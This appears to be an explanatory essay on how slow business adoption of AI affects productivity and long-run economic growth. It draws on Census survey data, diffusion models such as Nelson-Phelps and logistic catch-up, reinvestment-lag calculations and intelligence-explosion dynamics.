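Reliability matters more in a chain, because one bad step spoils the whole result. Suppose the data scientist rejects every faulty result and has the AI start again. If AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking the chain takes about 41 minutes on average, compared with 100 minutes for separate checks. If AI gets each step right only half the time, checking the chain takes four hours, while separate checks take three, as long as doing the work by hand.

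As a result, AI can improve for a while with little effect, until reorganizing the whole job suddenly becomes worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues present this as an explanation of the J-curve, but it is closer to a flat line followed by a jump, and it requires no hidden investment or initial loss.

Their evidence agrees with the model. The steps that people do with AI tend to be next to each other, and people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. But a language model supplied the order of the steps in each job, so the test depends on how closely that order matches the way people work.

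### Does the J-curve imply a delay or a cap?

Firms reorganize because they expect the return to cover the cost, so the J-curve in its basic form describes a delay. It doesn't show how large the eventual gain will be. The gain could be a level effect, as it is for the firm in the first example, which gets 3 percent ahead and then stops growing.

The delay can be long. According to the 2018 draft, the J-curve for software began in the 1990s, and more than twenty years later measured productivity was still falling further behind the true level. Firms kept increasing their spending on software, which kept postponing the catch-up in measured growth.

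Slow adoption could cap AI-driven growth if each new generation of AI made the previous reorganization worthless. The firm in the example breaks even only if its reorganization stays useful until the end of year 8. If a new generation of AI made it obsolete after year 5, the firm would have given up 15 units and got back only 6. The firm would do better to wait, so rapid progress in AI would be a reason to adopt less of it.

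But some of the investment would probably keep its value, since well-organized data and written procedures are useful with almost any later system. A firm that skipped several generations could also adopt all their improvements at once. So this kind of obsolescence would be more likely to keep output below what the technology allows than to slow output growth permanently. Older factories' experience suggests that adopting AI can make existing practices obsolete once, but the Census study doesn't show whether the loss recurs with each new generation.

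Slow adoption could also cap growth if firms couldn't build intangible capital any faster, however good AI became. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that each unit of capital costs more when a firm invests faster, which explains why a firm can't copy a successful competitor immediately. For example, assigning 10 percent of staff to reorganization may disrupt a business more than twice as much as assigning 5 percent.

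*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which this limit is severe. Automation depends on data, and where tasks are poor substitutes for one another, it advances in proportion to the logarithm of time, so it would progress as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. Using data from one task to help automate others can give a one-time boost but does not change the long-run speed. This would be close to a cap on growth, but the result comes from simulations and depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. AI agents might also loosen the limit by doing some of the reorganizing.

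### Could the J-curve excuse any disappointing figure?

Supporters of AI could use the J-curve to explain any result, by saying that the technology is working if productivity rises and that firms are investing if it falls.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in a 2018 draft that counting hidden investment in software and computers makes the US productivity slowdown larger, so they do not use it to explain the slowdown. Measured growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–17. With the hidden investment included, growth fell from 2.53 percent to 0.85 percent, because more growth had gone unmeasured in the earlier period.

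The equation also predicts that if spending on AI started to grow more slowly than the capital stock, measured productivity growth would rise above true growth. If spending slowed but measured growth did not improve in this way within several years, hidden investment would no longer be a good explanation for weak figures. Evidence that the firms that reorganized earliest, including those that later closed, never recovered their costs would also count against the J-curve. A lasting fall in the stock-market value of companies that had invested heavily in AI would be weaker evidence, but it would remove the main reason to believe they had built valuable hidden assets.

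National productivity figures are harder to interpret. The missing effect that Sarma and colleagues noted could mean that firms are still investing, or that AI is doing little for productivity. A rise of a percentage point could be the start of a lasting acceleration, a one-time gain, or partly the result of people finishing a reorganization and returning to their usual work.

But hidden investment could not mask explosive growth for long. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year while official figures showed 2 percent, and hidden investment accounted for the whole gap, then after three years hidden investment would make up more than half of total output. The largest such effect in the 2018 draft was about 1.6 percentage points of growth a year, from software at the end of the 1990s.

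## How widely and how deeply is AI used so far?

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026. Most of them used it in only a few parts of their work, and most businesses had not yet seen a clear effect on productivity or earnings.

People who argue about how fast AI is spreading often mix up three measures. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Depth is how much of their work it does. Results are changes in what a firm produces, earns or spends. Suppose one accountant in a firm of thirty uses a chatbot to tidy up a letter, while a competitor uses AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, to prepare every tax return. Both count equally in the share of firms that use AI, but only the competitor has changed how it works. Economic growth depends on depth and results, which are much harder to measure than breadth.

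### How many businesses use AI?

The most regular figures on how widely AI is used come from the US Census Bureau, which asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau has changed the question twice, so the answers can't be joined into a single series.

The Census Bureau at first asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes was 3.7 percent in autumn 2023, according to Taipei Times (2024), and about 10 percent in October 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording was not aimed at simple tasks such as drafting emails. Joining the two series would misleadingly show AI use rising by more than two thirds in a few weeks.

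The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of businesses answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The new name may have confused respondents, but nobody has established that it did. The table's figures since November 2025 come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census results.

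| Census question | First figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (autumn 2023) | about 10% (October 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

AI use has kept growing at a steady or rising pace. Under the old question, the share rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4.0 points the following year, according to Yu and colleagues. Under the broader question, it rose by 7.3 points in less than eleven months. Businesses have predicted their own use fairly well. In late April 2026, 23.0 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and 24.6 percent were using it by early October.

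Large firms use AI the most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine. Use also varies widely by industry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of extra questions in the Census survey, puts the rate at 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

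In early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national average, although Cowen expects sectors that government runs or subsidizes to adopt it slowly. Nursing homes and other residential facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. These figures measure how many businesses use AI but not how much each one uses it.

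### Why do other surveys give much higher figures?

Some surveys find two or three times as much AI use as the Census Bureau does. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap to measurement, since the surveys differ in who answers them and what they ask.

In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Surveying workers directly gives an even higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably used chatbots without their employer's involvement, and the person filling in the firm's Census form may not have known.

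Measured adoption also depends on which firms are surveyed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs found that 86 percent of small businesses whose owners had been through its training programme used AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), but owners who join such a programme are probably more ambitious than most.

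| Survey | Whose use it measures | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | US firms, each counted equally | 18% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | US firms, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Survey in Allen, November 2025 | Individuals using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms of executives in four countries | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Graduates of its small-business programme | 86% |

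Payment records don't rely on anyone's answers, but they can mismeasure AI use. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, and its customers may not be typical. Payment records also miss businesses that use only free tools and include those that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

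The Census series best measures how quickly AI use is changing because it covers businesses of every size and repeats the same question for long periods. The figures for individual workers better measure how many people have access to AI.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Most users appear to rely on AI for a small part of their work. Among the firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

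Workers show a similar pattern. The share using generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33 to 45 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which summarizes a working paper of the same name. In the paper, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. People doing very similar work therefore differ a good deal in whether they use AI, so the technology's limits can't be the only reason some don't.

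*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organizations, to count output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model generates. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors. Total output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, it rose about fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

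Tokens measure the volume of text, and a longer answer isn't necessarily more useful. If a firm used very little AI to begin with, AI may still do only a small part of its work after a fourfold rise. But the growth suggests that firms keep expanding their use of AI after they adopt it.

Use accelerated in early 2026 among both older and newer customers. If firms deepened their use mainly by learning and reorganizing, those that started earlier should have sped up earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably something that affected customers broadly. They don't identify it, but better models or new features are plausible explanations. If so, the limits of the technology had been holding back use even at firms that had already adopted it, as Patel argues.

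Use had spread well beyond programmers. Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of active users at the average firm, and managers and directors about 24 percent. More than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text with the product in a given week. Early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

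Among US public companies, the median firm that bought the product had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for firms that did not. Adopters had also spent more per employee over the years on research, sales and administration. Chatterji and colleagues treat this spending as a rough measure of intangible capital, which would make it easier to fit AI into existing work. The link between this spending and adoption was weaker outside technology and research-heavy industries, and it doesn't prove that the spending led firms to adopt.

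Yu and colleagues used a stricter measure of depth to score large American companies. A company scored 4 out of 5 if its annual report described AI in full production and an expected financial benefit from it, and 5 if AI was a core part of its strategy and operations. In 2025, 10 percent of companies scored 4 and 11 percent scored 5, up from 5 percent for the two groups combined in 2022. Technology companies were about 15 percent of the sample but two thirds of the companies that scored 5.

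American law prohibits materially misleading statements in annual reports, which should discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI, but they may leave out uses they consider unimportant. The scores are probably a better measure of which companies have built AI into their business than of how much their employees use it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much further use can go. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that staff worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose as employees took up new tools. Anthropic sells these tools and is studying itself, and an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Even so, the contrast with executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week suggests that most firms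 are far from the most intensive use that current models allow.

Depth also matters when comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI reached a quarter of American businesses less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT, while electricity took about 27 years to supply a quarter of the power in American factories. But the AI figure is the share of businesses that use the technology, and the electricity figure is the share of the work it did. If electricity had been measured the way AI is, a factory that ran one small motor alongside its steam engine would have counted in full. AI has spread to more users faster than electricity did, but it may not be nearly as far ahead in depth.

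### Have results changed?

Nine in ten executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. That output gain would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, the bottom of the range Cowen guessed for advanced AI.

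These forecasts are weak evidence about the long run. The executives predicted effects at their own firms, so the figures leave out companies that don't exist yet. The executives may also have been thinking of the AI they already knew.

In an August 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, meaning that they were extending them beyond trials. The figure was 27 percent a year earlier, according to *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, the software company Fullstory's summary of this and other surveys. The share of all respondents reporting an effect on earnings stayed at about 37 percent. This may be partly because it includes smaller organizations, where the share scaling agents stayed at 22 percent. Large companies that began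 in the past year may also still be paying for the reorganization that comes before any gain.

Business owners give more positive answers when survey questions are less precise. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93 percent of those using AI said it had helped their business, and 74 percent named efficiency and time savings as a major benefit. Yet 84 percent said it had not changed the size of their workforce, and only 18 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners count saved time as a benefit, but it raises measured productivity only if people use it to produce more or the business pays for fewer hours.

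Interviews by Anthropic's economists suggest why simple uses of AI have had so little effect. The economists held 66 conversations at 58 American customers, from law practices and hedge funds to a trucking firm, and examined nearly 300 uses of AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that the most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. Companies that handed out licences and waited usually got narrow uses of modest value. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject and interviewed only its own customers, but the finding is consistent with the history of group drive and unit drive in American factories.

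The same interviews suggest that surveys may miss some effects. Only two companies said AI had completely eliminated a role and put someone out of work, but about two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. An executive asked whether AI had changed employment might overlook people the firm never hired.

### Why can't early figures show where adoption will level off?

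New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt at first, then many, and growth slows as the technology reaches most of those who will ever use it. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

share using the technology = L / (1 + e<sup>−k(t − t₀)</sup>)

L is the ceiling, k is the speed of adoption, t is the date, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. In the early years, the curve can look almost the same whether the ceiling is high and far off or low and close.

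The three logistic curves in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. Each is fitted to the same two Census figures, 17.3 percent in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in October 2026, but assumes a different ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | April 2026 | October 2027 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of businesses | 20.5% | 31% | 39% |
| 60% of businesses | 20.3% | 34% | 53% |
| 100% of businesses | 20.2% | 35% | 71% |

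In April 2026 the adoption curves differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. The Census figure fell by 1.4 points between two consecutive surveys earlier that year, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Even in October 2027, the curve that levels off at 40 percent is only about 4 points below the one in which every business eventually adopts AI.

In late 2025, several observers saw signs that adoption was levelling off. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses. Under the broader question, use by businesses with at least 250 employees then rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to around 40 percent in October. The earlier fall may have been real for the narrower kind of use, but it did not begin a lasting plateau.

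The formula also assumes a fixed ceiling, which is unlikely while AI is improving. Businesses that have no use for AI today could find it worthwhile once it is better or cheaper, as mills with water wheels did with high-pressure steam.

Caution can also slow early adoption. Yu and colleagues cite a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which nobody knows whether a new technology will cause a disaster. Firms adopt it gradually at first and faster as years pass without one. In that case, slow early growth would be a poor guide to the later pace, although a serious accident could set adoption back.

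### Which evidence would favour delay, spreading or a cap?

The differences between firms are currently evidence that AI's gains will be spread out over time. Large technology companies have built AI into their operations much more often than other large companies, and big firms use it nearly twice as often as small ones. If retailers and builders took fifteen years to use AI as deeply as software companies did in 2025, the gains would arrive in one part of the economy after another. This evidence would weaken if the firms that are behind began to catch up quickly.

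If many kinds of firm suddenly began using AI more deeply, that would be evidence that slow adoption delays growth rather than capping it. Wide but shallow use could come just before such an increase, because many firms already have accounts, some experience and a few enthusiastic employees. Once AI could take over whole jobs, these firms could expand their use at about the same time. The acceleration across ChatGPT Enterprise customers in early 2026 is a small example, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the economy because it involved one product and firms that had already chosen to buy it.

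Slow adoption would cap growth only if firms stopped deepening their use of AI in some necessary work even as AI continued to improve. There is little sign of this so far. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organizations using AI in at least three functions rose from 51 to 56 percent in a year. Among the AI users that Goldman Sachs surveyed, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 to 42 percent in two years. But both figures describe firms that were already interested in AI, and a limit might not become visible until firms have finished the easier uses.

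Even if every business used AI, weak links could still cap growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Deeper use of AI in nursing homes and on building sites would be stronger evidence against a cap than another sevenfold rise in the text ChatGPT produces for large companies.

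## When does slow adoption change the long-run growth rate?

Firms can take decades to adopt each new technology without slowing long-run growth, as long as the technology keeps improving at the same pace. Slow adoption lowers long-run growth if it leaves the economy with less to invest in building more AI, or if firms can't improve faster than a certain rate, however far behind the latest technology they are.

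### If the frontier improves whatever firms do

The frontier is the best technology available, and practice is the technology in use. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled the gap between them to explain why education matters for growth. They argued that educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could tell promising ideas from bad ones. It made sense for farmers who got less out of the technical journals to wait until better-educated friends had tried a method successfully.

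In their models, the frontier F improves at a constant rate g, whatever happens in practice. The first model makes practice P equal to the frontier of w years ago:

P(t) = F(t − w) = e<sup>−gw</sup> × F(t)

Because the lag w doesn't change, practice also grows at rate g. The lag affects only how far behind it is. Suppose the lag is 20 years. If the frontier improves by 2 percent a year, practice is at 67 percent of the frontier. If the frontier improves by 30 percent a year, practice is at only a quarter of 1 percent of the frontier, but it too grows by 30 percent a year. (These rates compound continuously, as in the models, so 30 percent adds about 35 percent over a full year.)

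In this model, slow adoption only delays the acceleration. If the frontier's growth rate rose from 2 to 30 percent in 2035, practice would keep growing at 2 percent until 2055 and then jump to 30 percent.

Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable that firms would wait just as long however profitable the new methods were. In their second model, practice improves in proportion to the gap:

dP/dt = c × (F − P)

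Here c is the speed at which firms catch up. Dividing by P gives the growth rate of practice, c × (F/P − 1), which rises as firms fall further behind. In the long run, practice again grows at rate g and stays at c/(c + g) of the frontier.

Suppose the frontier grows by 30 percent a year and practice closes 5 percent of the gap each year (c is 5 percent). Practice falls behind until the frontier is seven times as high. The gap is then six times the level of practice, so closing 5 percent of it raises practice by 30 percent, and from then on practice grows as fast as the frontier. If the frontier's growth jumped from 2 to 30 percent, practice would take only five years to reach about 16 percent growth and ten to reach about 26 percent.

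Nelson and Phelps also found that the return to education is higher when the frontier moves faster. In the first model, shortening the lag by a year raises the level of technology in use by 2 percent if the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, and by 35 percent if it grows by 30 percent a year. Firms would therefore have a much stronger reason to adopt AI quickly than they had with electricity, so the lag might be shorter than it has been historically.

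### If firms can catch up only so fast

The second model assumes that a firm can improve at any speed if it is far enough behind. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare this with a logistic model, in which the growth rate of practice is

c × (1 − P/F)

The term in brackets can't be greater than 1, so practice can't grow faster than c. Benhabib and Spiegel also let each country make its own discoveries, which would raise this ceiling.

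One reason for a ceiling is that technology far ahead of a firm's own may be hard to use. A factory that keeps its records on paper gains little from software that needs years of digital data, however good the software is. Another reason is that firms learn from earlier adopters, and at first there are few of them.

The table compares the three models, with a 20-year lag in the first and c at 5 percent in the others.

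| How firms adopt | Frontier grows 2% a year | Frontier grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20-year lag | Practice grows 2%, at 67% of the frontier | Practice grows 30%, at 0.25% of the frontier |
| In proportion to the gap | Practice grows 2%, at 71% of the frontier | Practice grows 30%, at 14% of the frontier |
| Logistic, at most 5% a year | Practice grows 2%, at 60% of the frontier | Practice grows 5% and falls ever further behind |

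The models give the same growth rate and similar gaps unless the frontier improves faster than the ceiling. No general-purpose technology has ever made the whole frontier improve by 30 percent a year, so the history of steam, electricity and computers is little help in judging which model would describe AI.

Differences between countries give some evidence for a ceiling. Benhabib and Spiegel studied total factor productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with the United States as the frontier, and found that the logistic model fitted better. They estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling to start catching up. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, though they don't treat this count as a formal test of the model.

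The ceiling rose as people became better educated. By 1995, more schooling in the United States had also raised the requirement to 1.95 years of schooling, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. A ceiling can therefore hold an economy back for decades without being permanent.

None of this shows where the ceiling would be for a rich country adopting AI. The 5 percent in the table is illustrative, and China's sustained growth of around 10 percent suggests that a whole economy can go faster, although not all of that growth came from adoption. If the frontier grew by 30 percent a year, practice would always grow more slowly than the frontier under a ceiling of 25 percent. With a ceiling of 40 percent, it would settle at a quarter of the frontier's level and grow just as fast.

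### Barriers to adoption

Barriers to adopting technology can make a country much poorer without lowering its long-run growth rate. Parente and Prescott (1994), in *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development*, model barriers as increasing the investment a firm must make to adopt a more advanced technology. They fitted their model to steady American growth and to Japan's rapid growth after the Second World War, and concluded that the differences in barriers needed to explain the huge income gaps between countries were not implausibly large. In their model, a country that lowers its barriers grows fast for a while, then returns to the same long-run growth rate at a higher level of income.

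Whether barriers affect long-run growth depends on the adoption model. Suppose new rules cut the speed of catching up from 5 to 2.5 percent while the frontier grows by 30 percent a year. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, technology in practice drops from a seventh of the frontier level to a thirteenth, but it still grows by 30 percent a year in the long run. In the logistic model, its long-run growth falls from 5 to 2.5 percent a year.

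Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) also emphasize income levels in *Technology and Economic Development*. They list weak education, poor management, lack of credit and technology that doesn't suit local firms among the causes of slow adoption. These obstacles put a country further behind the frontier and make it poorer.

Most of this research is about countries that adopt technology developed elsewhere. If Nepal adopts computers late, American research hardly slows down. But the world as a whole has to pay for its own research, chips and power stations, so if most of it adopts AI late, there may be less money to improve AI.

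### If late adoption leaves less to reinvest

A lag does more harm when it delays output that would be reinvested. Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, and each dollar of capital, counting AI workers as capital, produces $1.50 of output a year. Each dollar of capital then pays for 30 cents of new capital every year. If the new capital starts producing immediately, the economy grows by 30 percent a year.

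Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay to this loop in an appendix. Let K be capital, s the share of output invested, and A the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. The economy sets aside sAK for investment, but the amount coming into use is I, which adjusts gradually:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = h × (sAK − I)

A higher h means faster adjustment, and the average lag is 1/h years. To find the long-run growth rate x, suppose capital and investment both grow at that rate. Then I = xK and dI/dt = x<sup>2</sup>K. Putting these into the second equation and dividing by K gives

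x<sup>2</sup> = h × (sA − x)

and the positive solution is

x = (−h + √(h<sup>2</sup> + 4hsA)) / 2

In this model the lag is staggered, because some investment comes into use soon and some much later. We can compare it with a fixed lag, in which every investment takes exactly T years. The capital coming into use today was paid for T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e<sup>−xT</sup>, so growth has to satisfy

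x = sA × e<sup>−xT</sup>

The table applies both formulas to a loop that would produce 30 percent growth without a lag. The last two columns give the no-lag growth rate, sA, needed for 30 percent growth with the lag. Erdil and Besiroglu do not give these figures, which are calculated from the formulas.

| Average lag | Growth, staggered lag | Growth, fixed lag | sA needed, staggered lag | sA needed, fixed lag |
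|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% | 24% | 39% | 40% |
| 3 years | 19% | 18% | 57% | 74% |
| 10 years | 13% | 10.5% | 120% | 600% |
| 20 years | 10% | 7% | 210% | 12,100% |

With the loop, a 20-year lag permanently reduces growth from 30 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, whereas it would only delay growth if the frontier moved by itself. The same lag reduces growth much less in a slow economy. If the loop would produce 3 percent growth without a lag, a staggered lag of 20 years reduces it to about 2.1 percent. At ordinary growth rates, people might barely notice a lag that would prevent explosive growth.

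The growth rate also depends on how widely the lag varies. When a staggered lag averages 20 years, 22 percent of investment still comes into use within five years, and the economy can reinvest the output from that investment. If instead half of all investment came into use at once and the other half took 40 years, the average lag would still be 20 years, but growth would be 15 percent. An average lag of 20 years is compatible with growth from 7 percent to almost 30 percent, depending on how much of the investment comes into use early.

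Differences in how quickly firms invest can help growth, because the fastest investors keep the feedback loop going while the rest catch up. This works only if the fast investments don't depend on the slow ones. If data centres take a year to build but the power lines they need take ten, the data centres can't run until the lines are finished.

The calculation also assumes that every new investment faces the lag. Suppose instead that firms spent 20 years reorganizing once and could then put each new AI system to work immediately. Growth would reach 30 percent after the reorganization, so the lag would only delay it. Every new power station takes time to build, but a firm may not have to redesign every job each time it buys more AI. But if each generation of AI made the previous reorganization obsolete, firms would face the lag again each time.

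Research can create the same problem even if machines come into use quickly. Suppose actual output funds research, so that the frontier grows by 30 percent a year if firms always use the latest technology, and proportionally more slowly if they are behind. Suppose also that firms catch up in proportion to the gap, with c at 5 percent. The equations are then the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's, with c in place of h, and long-run growth is 10 percent. With the same c, long-run growth was 30 percent when the frontier improved regardless of what firms did.

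### Why Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect minor

Erdil and Besiroglu expect investment delays of a few years, not decades. In their example, the average lag is 1/(sA), or about three years and four months when sA is 30 percent. Growth then falls to 62 percent of what it would have been without the lag, from 30 percent to about 18.5 percent.

That is enough to bring growth below their threshold for explosive growth, but they consider the effect small compared with the uncertainty about everything else. For example, if an AI worker costs ten times as much as they estimate, growth in their main calculation falls from 30 percent to about 6 percent. They suggest ignoring the delay and choosing somewhat more cautious values for the other inputs.

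Their rule of thumb for when delays matter seems to contain a mistake. In the appendix, they put A at 2/3 a year and conclude that a delay has to be much longer than 18 months to have a substantial effect. But their main calculation implies that A is about 1.5 a year, which would change the 18 months to eight. This doesn't affect their example, because the delays they expect are longer than either figure.

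A more important limitation is that their appendix covers only the time between paying for AI workers and putting them to use, not decades of reorganization like those in American factories. If that kind of lag applied to every round of investment, the effect would no longer be minor.

Cheaper AI could compensate for a staggered lag much more easily than for a fixed one. With a staggered lag averaging 20 years, growth would still reach 30 percent if the cost of an AI worker fell from their estimate of $15,000 to about $930. With a fixed lag of 20 years, the cost would have to fall below $3. Computing has become cheaper by factors of around 16 within a decade or two, but a factor of 5,000 would take much longer, and by then other shortages would probably matter more.

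### If firms can pay to go faster

Firms can usually shorten an adoption lag somewhat by paying for overtime, hiring consultants or running the old and new systems side by side. Economists call the extra expense of investing faster an adjustment cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume such costs. GATE, a model of AI automation that Epoch AI published in 2025, also includes them, alongside a growth model in which investment responds to AI's progress.

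A simple version shows how adjustment costs affect long-run growth. Suppose the economy loses m × x<sup>2</sup> for each dollar of capital when it grows at rate x. What it sets aside has to pay for both the new capital and the loss:

x + m × x<sup>2</sup> = sA

This is the equation for a staggered lag, with m in place of the average lag. When m is 10 and sA is 30 percent, growth is 13 percent. Each dollar of capital provides 30 cents a year for investment, of which 13 cents become new capital and 17 cents go to overtime, mistakes and disruption.

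Costs of this kind slow growth but don't cap it. If AI became productive enough to double sA to 60 percent, growth would rise from 13 to 20 percent. Growth is capped only if adoption reaches a speed that more spending can't increase. For instance, if every change needed a person's approval, and the number of people and the time each decision took stayed the same, better AI would not raise the limit.

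### Can growth keep accelerating despite a delay?

The calculations so far assume that doubling capital doubles output. If AI also does research, doubling capital could more than double output, and growth would keep accelerating. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output then becomes infinite by a definite date. They test investment delays only in the simpler case of steady growth.

The philosopher Toby Ord examines how a delay affects this kind of acceleration in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since a real process would hit some limit first. But models that head towards infinity predict much more abrupt change than models in which growth merely accelerates.

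His analysis depends on the generation time, which is how long one pass through the feedback loop takes, for example from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If the generation time is always at least a year, the loop can run at most ten times in a decade. Each run adds a finite amount, so ten runs can't add up to infinity, however large the improvements are.

Growth can still accelerate. Suppose an economy starts with output of 1, and in each round its output rises by 0.3 times the square of its current level. If this increase happened continuously at the same annual rate, output would become infinite after three years and four months. With one-year rounds, output would be only 2.8 times its starting level after three years. The table shows later rounds and compares them with ten-year rounds.

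| Round | Growth over the round | Annual growth if a round takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 54% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 84% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 153% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 389% | 17% |
| 7 | 1,903% | 35% |

With ten-year rounds, the economy looks ordinary for three decades, but growth passes 30 percent a year in the seventh decade. A recurring lag therefore delays explosive growth in this case, whereas it permanently reduced the growth rate in the case where doubling capital only doubled output. People who expect AI to automate research as well as production have good reason to treat a long lag as a delay, unless new ideas become so hard to find that growth stops accelerating.

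The generation time could also get shorter. Ord discusses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research needed to double the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster AI completes the next in one year and the one after that in six months. All the doublings together, even infinitely many, would take four years. Output becomes infinite by a definite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If they shrank from one year to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total would grow without limit, and output would still be finite at every date.

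Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. Improving the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving the way developers train it can take months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He thinks it plausible that AI progress would accelerate while the generation time fell, continue at a high but steady rate once the generation time reached its minimum, and eventually level off.

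This analysis covers AI's abilities. The loop for economic output is probably slower because it also includes building factories and power stations. If each round raised output by 30 percent and took at least three years, growth would settle at about 9 percent a year. So AI could improve very rapidly at software tasks while the economy grew much more slowly.

### When copying is the source of growth

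In some economic models, nobody invents anything, so growth comes only from adopting existing ideas, and slower adoption lowers the growth rate. In Perla and Tonetti's *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014), unproductive firms give up some current profit to copy better ones. In Lucas and Moll's *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014), people divide their time between producing and looking for others with better ideas. In both models, average productivity keeps rising because there is always someone better to learn from.

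In these models, anything that makes copying slower or more expensive permanently lowers the long-run growth rate, because growth comes from adoption. No separate technological frontier keeps improving while firms wait.

AI doesn't fit these models very well, because AI developers can improve their systems while most firms still use old ones. But some of the knowledge needed to use AI comes from the firms themselves. For example, an insurer may discover which parts of a claim AI can handle without checks, and other insurers may then copy its method. The more AI's benefits depend on discoveries like this, the more slow copying between firms would lower long-run growth as well as delay it.

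### How to tell which case applies

The effect of an adoption lag on long-run growth depends partly on whether the delayed output would have been reinvested in more AI, machines or research. It also depends on whether adoption has a maximum speed that better frontier technology and more spending can't raise.

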